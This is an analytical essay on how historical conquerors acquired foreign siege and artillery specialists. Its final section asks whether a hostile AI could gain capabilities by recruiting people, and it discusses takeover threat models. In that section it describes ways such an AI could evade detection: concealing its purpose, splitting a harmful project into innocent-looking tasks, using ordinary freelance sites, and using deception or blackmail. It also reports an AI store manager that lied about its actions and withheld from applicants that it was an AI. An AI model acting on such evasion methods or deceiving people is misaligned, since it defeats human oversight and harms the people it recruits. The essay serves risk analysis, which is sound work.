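When the Mongols moved specialists, they moved their families too, as they did with Hülegü's siege crews and the engineers sent to Xiangyang. They also tried to get families out of enemy hands. According to the official history of the Jin, the Mongols besieging Kaifeng in 1232 demanded 27 households, including those of well-known scholars, as well as bowmakers, embroiderers, falconers and the relatives of people who had already come over. Handing over those relatives would have meant that the Mongols, rather than the Jin, could threaten them.

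Yelü Liuge, a Khitan, had commanded a thousand households on the Jin's northern frontier. According to his *Yuan shi* biography, many phrases of which appear in Chinese Notes' *Glossary and Vocabulary for History of Yuan*, the Jin suspected the Khitans of disloyalty and ordered each Khitan household to live between two Jurchen ones. Liuge no longer felt safe, so he fled and raised a rebel army, which reportedly grew to more than 100,000 within months. He then joined forces with the Mongols.

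The Jin sent an envoy to win Liuge back with a high salary. He evidently refused, because they next sent an army of reportedly more than 400,000 men against him. Pay could not easily make up for how the Jin had treated his people, but grievance was not his only reason to refuse. By then his followers had made him their king, and the Jin might well have executed him whatever they promised.

Liuge later went to see Chinggis Khan, who asked how many households he had and demanded 3,000 people as hostages to secure the Khitans' loyalty. Chinggis Khan sent 300 Mongols to collect them. Some of Liuge's officers told the Khitans that he was dead, rebelled and killed nearly all of the 300. The demand for hostages helped turn many Khitans against the Mongols, but it may not have been the only cause, because one of the officers also feared punishment over his marriage.

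Holding one person worked better. Liuge's eldest son, Xueshe, spent years in Chinggis Khan's following and took a lance wound in Central Asia. When Liuge died, his widow asked that Xueshe come home to inherit his father's title. Chinggis Khan was at first unwilling to let him go, saying that Xueshe was now a Mongol.

Not every Khitan shared Liuge's grievance. When Chinggis Khan told Yelü Chucai that he had taken revenge on the Jin for the Khitans, Chucai replied that his father and grandfather had served the Jin, and that he could not regard his own lord as an enemy. The answer reportedly impressed Chinggis Khan, who kept him at court.

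### The life of Guo Baoyu

According to his biography in the *Yuan shi*, Guo Baoyu changed sides because he believed the Jin were doomed. He came from Huazhou, in north-western China, and his family claimed descent from Guo Ziyi, a famous Tang dynasty general. He knew astronomy and military theory and was a good rider and archer. Late in the Jin period he held a noble title and commanded troops at Dingzhou, south-west of Zhongdu.

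In 1210 Venus appeared in the daytime sky. Guo supposedly took this to mean that the northern army would come south and that heaven would change the ruling house. The next year the Mongols surprised a Jin army that was building a frontier fort. Its commanders fled, and Guo surrendered with all his men.

Muqali brought Guo to Chinggis Khan, who asked how to conquer northern China. Guo warned him not to underestimate it, and advised him to subdue the warlike peoples to the south-west first and use them against the Jin. He also proposed laws for the new state. The resulting code banned needless killing on campaign, reserved the death penalty for serious crimes and set rules for drafting soldiers. Parts of the code seem to date from after 1211, since it fixed how much land a Chinese household had to own before it owed a soldier, and the Mongols governed few such households in 1211.

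Chinggis Khan was also worried about enemy cities on steep mountains. Guo answered that only a city in the sky would be out of reach. The khan liked the answer and gave him a command. From 1213, Guo fought under Muqali in northern China.

Guo then went west with Chinggis Khan. The biography dates this to 1214, about five years too early. An arrow hit him in the chest, and Chinggis Khan had him placed inside the belly of an ox until he revived. During a battle at the Syr Darya, a river in Central Asia, Guo shouted that the enemy's western line was running, and it broke. After the fall of Samarkand the army reached the Amu Darya, where the enemy had built more than ten forts and drawn up ships in the river. When the wind rose, Guo had his men shoot fire arrows at the ships, and the flames spread from one to the next.

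Guo helped chase the ruler of Khwarazm south towards India. In the mountains, where the snow was reportedly about six metres deep, he asked Chinggis Khan to grant titles to the spirits of the mountains and rivers. He later became a judge and died in the Helan mountains, near the old Western Xia capital. His sons also fought for the Mongols, and his grandson Guo Kan went west with Hülegü.

Guo contributed advice, local knowledge and nerve more than engineering, at least in this account, which doesn't mention a trebuchet. The account probably flatters him, especially if it goes back to a funerary inscription, since a family would prefer to say that an ancestor surrendered because he read the will of heaven, not because his commanders ran away. Fear of death explains the surrender just as well, but it doesn't explain why he stayed for the next ten years or more, rising in rank, when he had chances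 to desert.

There is better evidence from Shanxi, the province west of Zhongdu, that people believed the Jin were finished. The historian Qu Dafeng writes that many Jin officials threw away their seals and left after the emperor moved to Kaifeng in 1214. Local strongmen raised bands to defend their home districts. Several had been minor Jin officials, including a registrar and a county clerk. They saw that the Jin were losing, and many submitted to the Mongols. The Mongols took them along to attack cities and gradually gave them hereditary control of their own districts. A strongman who waited too long might have lost his place to a rival, so the promise of rank encouraged people to submit early.

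What specialists said about their motives also depended on their audience. The astronomer Nasir al-Din Tusi lived for years among the Isma'ilis and dedicated a book on ethics to one of their governors. When Maymun-Diz surrendered in 1256, he left it and joined Hülegü. He then wrote a new preface saying that his circumstances had forced him to praise his former hosts. That may be true, but he could hardly have written anything else in his new position.

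### Refusal, flight and bad work

In 1233 the Mongols captured Qiang Shen, the inventive commander of Luoyang's defenders. His guards offered to spare his life if he would kneel facing north, towards their ruler. When they turned him north by force, he twisted his head back to the south, and they killed him. They apparently gave no thought to his "arresting trebuchet". An army could lose a valuable specialist because the soldiers who caught him cared only about his submission.

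The official history of the Jin recorded this refusal because it honoured officials who died for the dynasty. An ordinary carpenter who refused to work probably died without anyone writing down his name. Chroniclers in a conqueror's service had little reason to describe engineers who ran away, and the families of runaways did not supply the *Yuan shi* with biographies. The evidence of fleeing caulkers in Egypt is good only because officials wrote to one another to catch them and the letters survived.

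Sabotage is even harder to find, because it would have looked like an accident. A founder could let damp into a mould, and a trebuchet builder could set the sling slightly wrong. Hong Taiji suspected sabotage at Songshan, probably wrongly. The lack of recorded sabotage is therefore weak evidence that it was rare.

### Checking work one could not do

A ruler could test some products without understanding how they were made. When Sun Wei presented a new kind of armour, Chinggis Khan shot at it himself. The arrows did not pierce it, and he gave Sun a Mongol name and a gold badge of office. Qubilai watched a trial trebuchet in his capital before sending its builders to Xiangyang, and Mehmed tested his great gun at Edirne. These trials could expose a fraud, but a machine that shot well once in the capital could still break down after a week at a siege.

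A deadline was another simple test. In 1220 Chinggis Khan's army came to a river in Central Asia that it could not cross. Zhang Rong, a former Jin officer in charge of military craftsmen, suggested building boats. Chinggis Khan asked how long this would take, and Zhang said a month. He built a hundred boats, the army crossed, and the khan rewarded him. Chinggis Khan could judge the result without knowing how to build a boat. But he had to accept Zhang's estimate of the time, and a cautious expert could ask for more than he needed.

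Administrators' skills took longer to test. Around 1230 some of Ögödei's advisers wanted to turn northern China into pasture. Yelü Chucai said that taxing the region instead would bring in 500,000 ounces of silver a year, along with silk and grain, and Ögödei told him to try. In 1231 Chucai's tax officials laid their registers, silver and silk in front of Ögödei at Datong. Ögödei was delighted and put Chucai in charge of the administration.

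Other experts could also help, as they did at the Egyptian shipyard that turned away the embroiderers. But rivals also competed for the ruler's favour. In 1239 a merchant named Abd al-Rahman offered to collect 2.2 million ounces of silver a year from northern China, twice the existing amount. Chucai protested that anyone could raise more by taxing people more harshly, and that the people would turn to banditry. Ögödei accepted the offer anyway. It would have taken him much longer to learn how the collection affected the region than to count the silver it brought in.

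## What a conqueror needs to make use of foreign skills

Ögödei knew little about taxation, but he could still profit from Yelü Chucai's officials because he could judge their work by the silver they brought him. Research on modern companies suggests that this should have been harder. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects.

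In 1209 the Mongols had almost no knowledge related to siege warfare, yet six years later they held the Jin capital. If armies also need related knowledge to learn a new skill, the Mongols should have been among the last people to master sieges.

### Why knowledge makes learning easier

Cohen and Levinthal start with individuals, who remember new facts better when they can connect them to old ones. In an experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they already understood the underlying concepts.

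An organisation also needs someone to watch the outside world and explain what is useful there. Cohen and Levinthal call this person a gatekeeper, who they say achieves little if colleagues know too little to follow the explanation. Members also have to know who knows what. These abilities build up over time, so a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, and may not even notice what it is missing, a situation Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout".

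The Mongols' success seems less strange given how many non-Mongols served in their army. The first specialists to join gave the army some of the knowledge it needed to find and use later ones. Most of Muqali's troops, for example, came from peoples the Jin had ruled, and an officer who had once defended a Jin city could probably tell which captured engineers were worth keeping. Alihaiya, the Uyghur general who urged Qubilai to send to Iran for trebuchet builders, was a gatekeeper in Cohen and Levinthal's sense. Registers of craftsmen also recorded who had which skills.

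This doesn't explain how the Mongols managed with the first specialists, before they had any such help.

### Employing people instead of learning from them

The simplest way for a ruler to use a foreign skill is to employ people who already have it. Cohen and Levinthal considered the same option for firms, which can hire staff, pay consultants or buy another company. They thought it worked less well when the new knowledge had to fit closely with the firm's other activities. New technical staff can take a long time to become useful because they have to learn the firm's routines and particular needs. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and find it hard to write down.

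A trebuchet crew could do much of its work without being closely integrated into the rest of the army, which is partly why it suited the Mongols to keep foreign units separate. In May's view, the key to the Mongols' success was learning to use these units effectively on the battlefield.

Conquerors took longer to benefit from foreign specialists when the specialists' work had to be coordinated with everyone else's. The Manchus cast their first European-style gun in 1631 but did not storm a city through a breach until Tashan in 1642. Captives could supply the gun, but the army had to learn how to combine it with an assault. This delay supports Cohen and Levinthal's argument quite well.

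Conquerors also had to recognise which skills were real. The Mongols employed weather magicians (*jadachi*), who tried to summon storms with bezoars, stones from animals' stomachs. May thinks the Mongols adopted the practice from Turkic peoples they had defeated. In July 1231, when a stronger Jin army was pressing Tolui's retreating force, a Qangli Turk performed the ritual. Three days of rain and a day of snow reportedly followed. Tolui's men, who had raincoats and felt coats, took shelter, then attacked and destroyed the weakened Jin army.

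Many other accounts describe storms that hit the side that had summoned them. May warns that Muslim and Confucian writers disliked shamans and may have enjoyed telling such stories. Even so, steppe armies apparently went on using weather magicians until the sixteenth century.

Siege engines were much easier to test than weather magic, since a magician could keep his reputation with only an occasional lucky storm. This helps explain how the Mongols managed with so little knowledge of engineering.

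### Money and reorganisation

Michael Horowitz offers a different theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that adopting a major military innovation depends on how much money it takes, especially for each unit of the technology, and how much organisational change it requires. Horowitz restates the theory in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), which explains that change is harder when it disrupts what a military sees as its main task or threatens the status of its elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force.

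The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and at first saw carriers mainly as a source of spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies turned carriers into mobile airfields.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, in *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a set of lecture slides, arranges Horowitz's examples by the two costs.

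| | Low financial cost | High financial cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Little organisational change** | chemical warfare (spreads fast) | nuclear weapons (medium) |
| **Much organisational change** | blitzkrieg, suicide bombing (medium) | carrier warfare (slow) |

The Mongols' siege units probably belong near the top left. The captured craftsmen needed food and some pay, and the horsemen hardly had to change. A cavalry commander might have resisted an order to have his men dismount and learn to dig mines, but he had little reason to object when five hundred Chinese and Khitans did siege work instead. The fleets that Qubilai sent to Japan were much more expensive, but they also required little change from his Mongol soldiers, who mainly had to board them.

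According to the theory, an innovation that is cheap and easy to adopt gives its first user only a short advantage. The counterweight trebuchet fits, since the Song and the Chams reportedly both had it within about ten years of its arrival at Xiangyang.

Separate units still help armies adopt new methods. In *Innovating in War*, Lopez (2019) argues that wartime innovations introduced into a larger army by a special-purpose organisation succeed when that organisation reduces both the risk and the organisational burden for the rest of the army. Chinggis Khan's siege corps kept the organisational burden low from the start. It took longer to show that the risk was worth taking, since Zhongdu's defenders repelled his assaults in 1214.

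Lin-Greenberg notes that Horowitz's theory ignores why states innovate. The Mongols had strong reasons to innovate in southern China, where humidity weakened their bows, and rice paddies and terraced hillsides hampered their horses. They needed infantry and ships whether or not these were easy to adopt.

The other weakness is that organisational flexibility is hard to measure. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups as a proxy. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum, that size was a better one. With medieval armies, historians risk calling an army flexible because it won and then explaining the victory by its flexibility.

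### One founder or six thousand engineers

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) uses absorptive capacity to explain why modern weapons have become harder to copy. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, but it matched the ship within three to five years. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and relied heavily on espionage, but Gilli and Gilli judged that twenty years later its aircraft was still inferior to its American counterpart.

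They attribute this to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Builders now need highly specialised equipment as well as information. Soviet spies, for example, learned how to make the quiet propellers of American submarines, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

The necessary knowledge has also become more tacit, and large organisations, rather than individuals, now hold it. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter, so one who defected or was kidnapped could give a rival at best a fraction of what it needed.

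Orban could design a gun, make its mould and supervise the casting, though he needed labourers and assistants. Ala al-Din and Isma'il could build and tune a large trebuchet. Their knowledge was also tacit, but one person or a small crew could hold most of it, so a ruler could acquire the skill by moving the people. Gilli and Gilli begin their history in the late nineteenth century, so the comparison with medieval craftsmen goes beyond their evidence, but it helps explain why two engineers could equip an army thousands of kilometres from home.

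Some older skills, such as building a fleet, also belonged to organisations. Gilli and Gilli point out that organisations are much less mobile than people, but conquerors sometimes acquired them whole. The Arabs took over the Egyptian offices and shipyards in place, and Kong Youde defected to the Manchus with his entire force. A spy or a recruiter could hardly have transferred either organisation.

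### The need for new specialists

A ruler who employs specialists but does not train others has to keep finding new ones. The Mongols did this for decades. Weapons and Warfare reports that Qubilai was still bringing in siege teams from the Huai River region before he asked Abagha for engineers. Three years after asking, he set up a Muslim siege unit, perhaps because he did not want to depend on two engineers.

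Relying on captured engineers made sense while the Mongols were still conquering. Training a Mongol horseman as an engineer would have taken a good archer from the army and probably produced a mediocre engineer, when the next captured city might contain better ones. The practice made less sense once expansion stopped, which may partly explain the Ilkhanate's later failures in Syria, although it still had some engineers to lend.

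Hereditary artisan households only partly preserved skills, because sons also needed regular work to practise on. A large trebuchet crew could lose much of its skill after twenty years without a siege, even if every family stayed on the register.

Modern states can lose skills in this way too. Gilli and Gilli describe how the United States tried to reproduce Fogbank, a material it needed to refurbish nuclear warheads. It had made the material in the 1980s but kept few records, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. The United States at least knew what it had lost, whereas a ruler who had never understood siege engineering might not have noticed that his crews were getting worse until they failed in a siege.

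The Ottomans and the Manchus did more to learn the skills themselves. The Ottomans later cast their own large guns, and the Manchus trained most of their artillery officers after appointing them. Most of these officers were Chinese, so the skill spread through the Manchu state more than among the Manchus.

### Five cases compared

The durations in this table are approximate.

| Case | Dates | Time | Channel | Prior related knowledge | Durability |
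|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab fleet | Egypt taken in the early 640s; attack on Cyprus in 649 | 7–8 years | officials kept in office, conscripted workers | perhaps some sailors, but no Mediterranean war fleet | more than a century, with continued conscription |
| Mongols in northern China | first siege of Western Xia in 1209; fall of Zhongdu in 1215 | 6 years | defectors, prisoners and recruits | almost none | decades, with repeated recruitment |
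| Counterweight trebuchets at Xiangyang | request to Iran in 1271; surrender in 1273 | 2 years | loan from a relative | considerable, through Chinese siege crews | a Muslim siege unit about two years after the surrender |
| Orban's guns | hired in 1452; siege in 1453 | 1 year | pay | considerable, through other founders and earlier guns | large Ottoman-cast gun by 1464 |
| Manchu cannon | defeat at Ningyuan in 1626; first gun in 1631 | 5 years | captured founders, then defectors | little with heavy guns | eight Chinese banners by 1642, and still growing |

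The two conquerors with the most related knowledge took the least time, as Cohen and Levinthal would predict, but this result depends heavily on the starting point. For Orban and Xiangyang, the table starts when the ruler hired or asked for a specialist. For the Mongols and the Manchus, it starts when they first had trouble taking a city. If we start with the failed Ottoman siege of 1422, Mehmed's success took 31 years. If we start with the beginning of the siege of Xiangyang in 1268, that case took almost five years.

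The end dates also mark different kinds of events. Zhongdu fell to a blockade in which engineers played little part, while the Manchus had not yet fired their first gun at an enemy by their end date. If we count until the Manchus broke through a city wall, their case took sixteen years. The table therefore gives only weak support to the idea that prior knowledge speeds up the process. It is better evidence that specialists could often start producing something useful within a year or two after a ruler found them.

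### The armies that never got in

All five cases come from famous conquests, which probably makes acquiring a skill look easier than it was. Nobody knows how often recruiting specialists failed, but suppose that twenty conquerors recruited them to take walls they could not take alone, and only five succeeded. If we studied only those five, recruitment would seem to work every time, even though it failed in fifteen of the twenty cases.

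The Mongols may have been unable to make full use of their foreign siege skills in Central Europe. Pow attributes their withdrawal in 1242 to the region's fortifications. They had been recruiting siege specialists for about thirty years by then, so if Pow is right, they had the skill but could not bring enough men and suitable engines to use it there.

The Avars at Thessalonica, who built stone-throwers quickly but mostly missed with them, are closer to what we need.

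Parts of Europe were also slow to adopt siege guns. According to Peifer, areas with few people or no towns kept their old ways of fighting for decades after cannon had made medieval walls obsolete elsewhere. These areas may have lacked gun founders and money, but they also had fewer strong walls to attack, so we can learn little from them about conquerors who needed the skill and failed to get it.

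An army that learns slowly can look like one that could not learn if its wars end too soon. If the Manchu wars had ended in 1628, historians would remember an army that failed twice at Ningyuan and never learned to use heavy cannon. Some of the steppe armies that gave up at walls might have captured cannon founders, as the Manchus did, if they had fought for a few more years.

A fair test would include groups that did not adopt an innovation. Horowitz does this with suicide bombing in *The Diffusion of Military Power*. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book, he asks why the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it although al-Qaeda did. He argues that older groups which had succeeded with other methods found the organisational change too great.

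The historical database Seshat could be a starting point for a similar comparison of conquerors. It records which siege engines each state or society had and which it lacked. A researcher could pick out those that lacked engines when they fought walled neighbours, then check which of them acquired some and whether they had specialists within reach.

The main difficulty would be missing evidence. Many of Seshat's entries say only that the literature does not mention an engine, and at least one treats this as evidence that the society had none. That may be reasonable for a well-documented state, but many steppe armies left no records of their own. If one besieged a city for a summer and failed to take it, its enemies' chronicles might record only a raid.

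## Whether AI systems could gain abilities by recruiting people

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* is the main source of the comparison between a hostile AI and a conqueror. It argued that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region even if its technology and diplomacy are only somewhat better than its opponents'. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, but at the final assault on Tenochtitlan two years later he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Europeans, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

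In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo argued that a conqueror does not have to fight everyone at once, and that each victory brings allies who help win the next one. He therefore thought it too simple to picture, as some people had, an AI that starts out in a laboratory with little money and so needs almost godlike technology to beat the rest of the world combined. Similarly, people with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers.

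Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that the conquests in the Americas succeeded mainly because of smallpox and other Old World diseases. Kokotajlo added a caveat that the conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Disease played no part in Afonso's victories, and Cortés was still vastly outnumbered after the epidemic. Barnett replied that when a society loses most of its people, its chain of command collapses too, leaving it weaker than an intact society of the same size. This point seems strong for the Incas, whose civil war followed an epidemic, but weaker for Mexico, where Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and found allies before smallpox spread.

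In the discussion after the talk, one reader raised another objection, pointing out that the peoples of Mexico were often hostile to one another and were looking for partners of their own. The Tlaxcalans may have thought they were using Cortés against the Aztecs. They fought under their own leaders, like the Turks who helped Heraclius, so they do not fit the definition of an acquired capability very well. The same reader noted that the Spanish left local elites and systems of tribute and labour in place for years, which is closer to what the Arabs did in Egypt.

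The conquistadors had better weapons than the people they fought and mostly needed more people and local knowledge. The Mongols of 1209, by contrast, badly needed skill in siege engineering, and they got much of it from the people they were attacking. If an AI could also gain skills it lacked by recruiting people, its initial limits would be a poor guide to what it could do a few years later.

Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about risks from AI, comes close to this argument. Among the ways AIs without bodies could defeat humanity, he includes recruiting people through promises, deception or threats. These recruits could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities might not realise that an AI controlled them. But Karnofsky's main point is about how many AIs there could be. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could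 then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

Karnofsky takes it for granted that the AIs want to defeat humanity, and leaves the reasons for later. With the same assumption, the argument about recruitment needs four premises:

1. A hostile AI would lack something that people have.
2. Enough people would supply it.
3. The AI could direct those people and check their work.
4. It could do all this before anyone stopped it.

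### What an AI would lack

Chinggis Khan needed engineers mainly for what they knew. AI systems already have much technical knowledge, so an AI would more likely recruit people for their manual skill, physical access and legal standing.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. One would expect this result if much of laboratory skill is tacit, but the models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at teaching it.

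How many people an AI could use for laboratory work depends heavily on whether current models can coach a beginner through the procedure. If they can, it might be able to use almost anyone with access to a laboratory. Otherwise, it would need trained laboratory workers, who are much scarcer and more likely to ask what the work is for.

An AI can also hire people for tasks that require a body. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, lists driving cars, moving objects and dealing with other people face to face. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) surveys AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser or email. It adds that people can provide access that depends on their identity. An agent may be unable to pass an identity check itself, but it can pay a person to do so.

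An AI's lack of legal standing is a harder obstacle to recruiting people. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), no legal system recognises an AI as a legal person when it hires people. The startup Andon Labs runs a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, where an AI agent called Luna makes the business decisions. But Andon Labs signed the lease, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company is also the formal employer of the two full-time workers. An AI acting against its owners' wishes would need some other person or company to sign on its behalf.

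The first premise therefore looks sound for now. Better robots could eventually make it false, but that would hardly be reassuring, because an AI with good robots would have less need to recruit people.

### Who would take the job

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to use RentAHuman, a dedicated website for hiring people, to post tasks, choose workers and pay them. By December, the site was advertising more than 787,000 worker profiles.

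Many of the tasks on the platform are odd. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes an offer of €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and record a video. Someone did it, although the listing gave no reason. In Budapest, an artist testing the platform paid someone $70 to hold a sign for two hours that read "An AI hired me for this job."

The founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. Two studies tried to measure how many listings come from the agents themselves and reached quite different figures. Mehta and Deshkumar's *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found that 99 of 303 listings collected on 20 February, about a third, had come in through channels meant for software. YeckehZaare's *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) found that only 72 of 779 listings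 from 31 May, or 9%, had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester.

The share may have fallen, but the studies also measured different things. A person can post through a software channel, so the February figure may include listings posted by people. The May labels depend on what users and platforms enter, and in February almost every listing carried the label "human", including all 99 from the software channels. The 72 listings in May also came from only 20 displayed names. Some agents probably hire people on their own initiative, though nobody knows how common this is. Semafor mentions one that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

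The supply of workers far exceeds the demand. The 303 listings in February offered a median payment of $25 per worker and had attracted 50,953 applications, but by Mehta and Deshkumar's breakdown, requesters had filled only about 295 of the 12,049 places. When YeckehZaare checked the two rival sites again in August, one had no open listings and the other had four.

Some of the February listings were for help with fraud or impersonation, but applying on a website does not show that someone would do the work. Mehta and Deshkumar did not track the workers, so it is unclear how many people did the worst tasks.

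AI systems can also talk people into things. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating is a better stand-in for recruitment than changing one's mind, since the person has to give something up. But a donation is still a small, ordinary act, and donors rarely have to worry that they are helping an enemy.

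Slow, hidden persuasion seems to work much less well than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. An AI seeking help would probably do better to ask for it outright, perhaps with a false reason, than to convert people gradually.

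Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes workers at Andon Market who found having an AI employer "nauseating and disgusting". But dislike did not always stop captured specialists from serving their conquerors, since fear, pay and grievance could outweigh it. A recruit may also never learn who the employer is. Orban knew whose city his guns would hit, but someone paid $25 to photograph a building may not know what the picture is for.

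The second premise is well supported for short, simple tasks, but the evidence is much weaker for rare skills. Liteplo says the jobs are basic because the company is concentrating on things anyone can do, although people also post skilled work such as security audits. Kong Youde's gunners, by contrast, had trained and fought together before they joined the Manchus. No study shows an AI agent recruiting people like that for months of sensitive work.

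### Managing people without seeing the work

Andon Labs has tested how well AI agents manage staff. One agent, Luna, had a budget of $100,000 and a company card to set up a profitable shop. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after one call of five to fifteen minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

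Luna was worse at supervising people. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presents the case as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human manager would probably have acted much sooner.

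The company's café in Stockholm had similar trouble. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the agent, Mona, arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got permits for outdoor seating. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Less than a month after opening, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. When old orders dropped out of it, Mona could no longer take them into account.

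Mona made other mistakes because it had never been inside the café. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

Stronger models released since these trials began may well forget less, but the eggs point to a problem that better memory would not solve. The baristas could correct Mona because they knew what a café was for. A hostile AI would have to hide its purpose from most of its recruits, who could then correct only the mistakes they recognised. The engineers at Xiangyang served a foreign ruler, but they knew their machines were meant to smash a city and could adjust them accordingly.

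AI agents may be good at choosing people. Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* describes a trial that randomly assigned some of its more than 70,000 job applicants to an AI interviewer called Anna and others to human recruiters. Early results favoured Anna. However, human recruiters made every final hiring decision, and Anna told applicants at the start that it was an AI.

Checking the work is harder. The listings that YeckehZaare examined often ask workers to prove they have done the job, as the table shows.

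| Requirement | Share of 779 listings |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 57.8% |
| Photo | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
| Video | 26.6% |
| Repeated checks | 19.4% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |

These are requests, and the study did not examine what workers sent back. A video is decent evidence that someone walked around a square, but poor evidence that a worker kept a sample sterile or tightened a bolt properly. Chinggis Khan could test a new suit of armour by shooting at it himself, whereas an AI would have to trust cameras and sensors or pay a second person to inspect the first one's work.

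But an AI, unlike the khan, might know enough about the craft to ask awkward questions, spot an impossible measurement or notice that a craftsman had asked for twice the time he needed. It could also compare reports from many workers. So an AI might be better than Ögödei at judging whether an expert's account was plausible, but worse at finding out whether it was true.

For now, such management is mostly experimental. RentAHuman's profile at the startup investor Y Combinator mentions trials that include an AI-managed laundromat. As of September 2026, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* had found no general protocol that agents could use to recruit, pay and verify people for any kind of work. An AI could do without one, as small employers do, but it would have to make arrangements for each job. The third premise holds for short tasks with a visible result. For long projects, the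 best current evidence comes from shops where people repeatedly intervened.

### Who would notice

Luna's and Mona's mistakes are well known because Andon Labs ran the experiments publicly. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that Luna lied about its actions and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. According to The Next Web, Luna was trying to hire a painter for the shopfront and apparently got stuck near the top of an alphabetical menu of countries. An AI working in secret would not publicize its mistakes, but the people it contacted might still tell others about them.

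Applicants cannot always tell that they are dealing with an AI. Luna, an AI, sometimes told applicants what it was only if they asked. It reasoned that mentioning this in a job advertisement would "likely deter good applicants". Luna kept quiet for ordinary business reasons, without anyone having told it to infiltrate anything.

Researchers could read RentAHuman's listings without logging in. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings as suspicious, with one false alarm. The platform had no such screening when they studied it. The screening result is probably too optimistic, because they wrote the rules after labelling the same listings by hand.

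The rules also work only when a listing looks suspicious. An AI could split a harmful project into harmless pieces, so that one person buys a part, another receives a parcel and a third rents a room. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that an AI could also avoid RentAHuman and use ordinary freelance sites such as Upwork, where its messages would look like any other client's. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that paid human work could become an unmonitored way for agents to gain abilities.

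Secrecy gets harder as the number of recruits grows. If each recruit independently has a 1% chance of becoming suspicious and telling someone who takes it seriously, the chance that nobody does is about 90% with ten recruits, 37% with a hundred, and below 1% with 500, the size of the first Mongol siege corps. Splitting up the work lowers the risk from each person but requires more recruits.

Conquerors had years to find specialists because their enemies, who knew they were at war, could not stop them. An AI might hire someone in an afternoon, but building a laboratory or a factory would still take months, and the authorities could shut it down at any point if they understood what it was.

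Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that in civil wars people can go from peace to fighting very quickly. However, nearly everyone would lose from an AI takeover, so people would have more reason to unite than the sides in a civil war usually have. The fourth premise seems weakest for a plan that needs many recruits over a long time. It is more plausible for a plan that needs only a few, or if the first people to notice cannot tell a hostile project from an eccentric customer, just as the walk in Porto would not have alarmed anyone.

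### Recruiting without an army

The main difference between an AI and the conquerors is that the conquerors could already use force. The Mongols could kill a craftsman who refused to work, or move his family to the other end of Asia. An AI on a server cannot do either, though it might be able to blackmail people.

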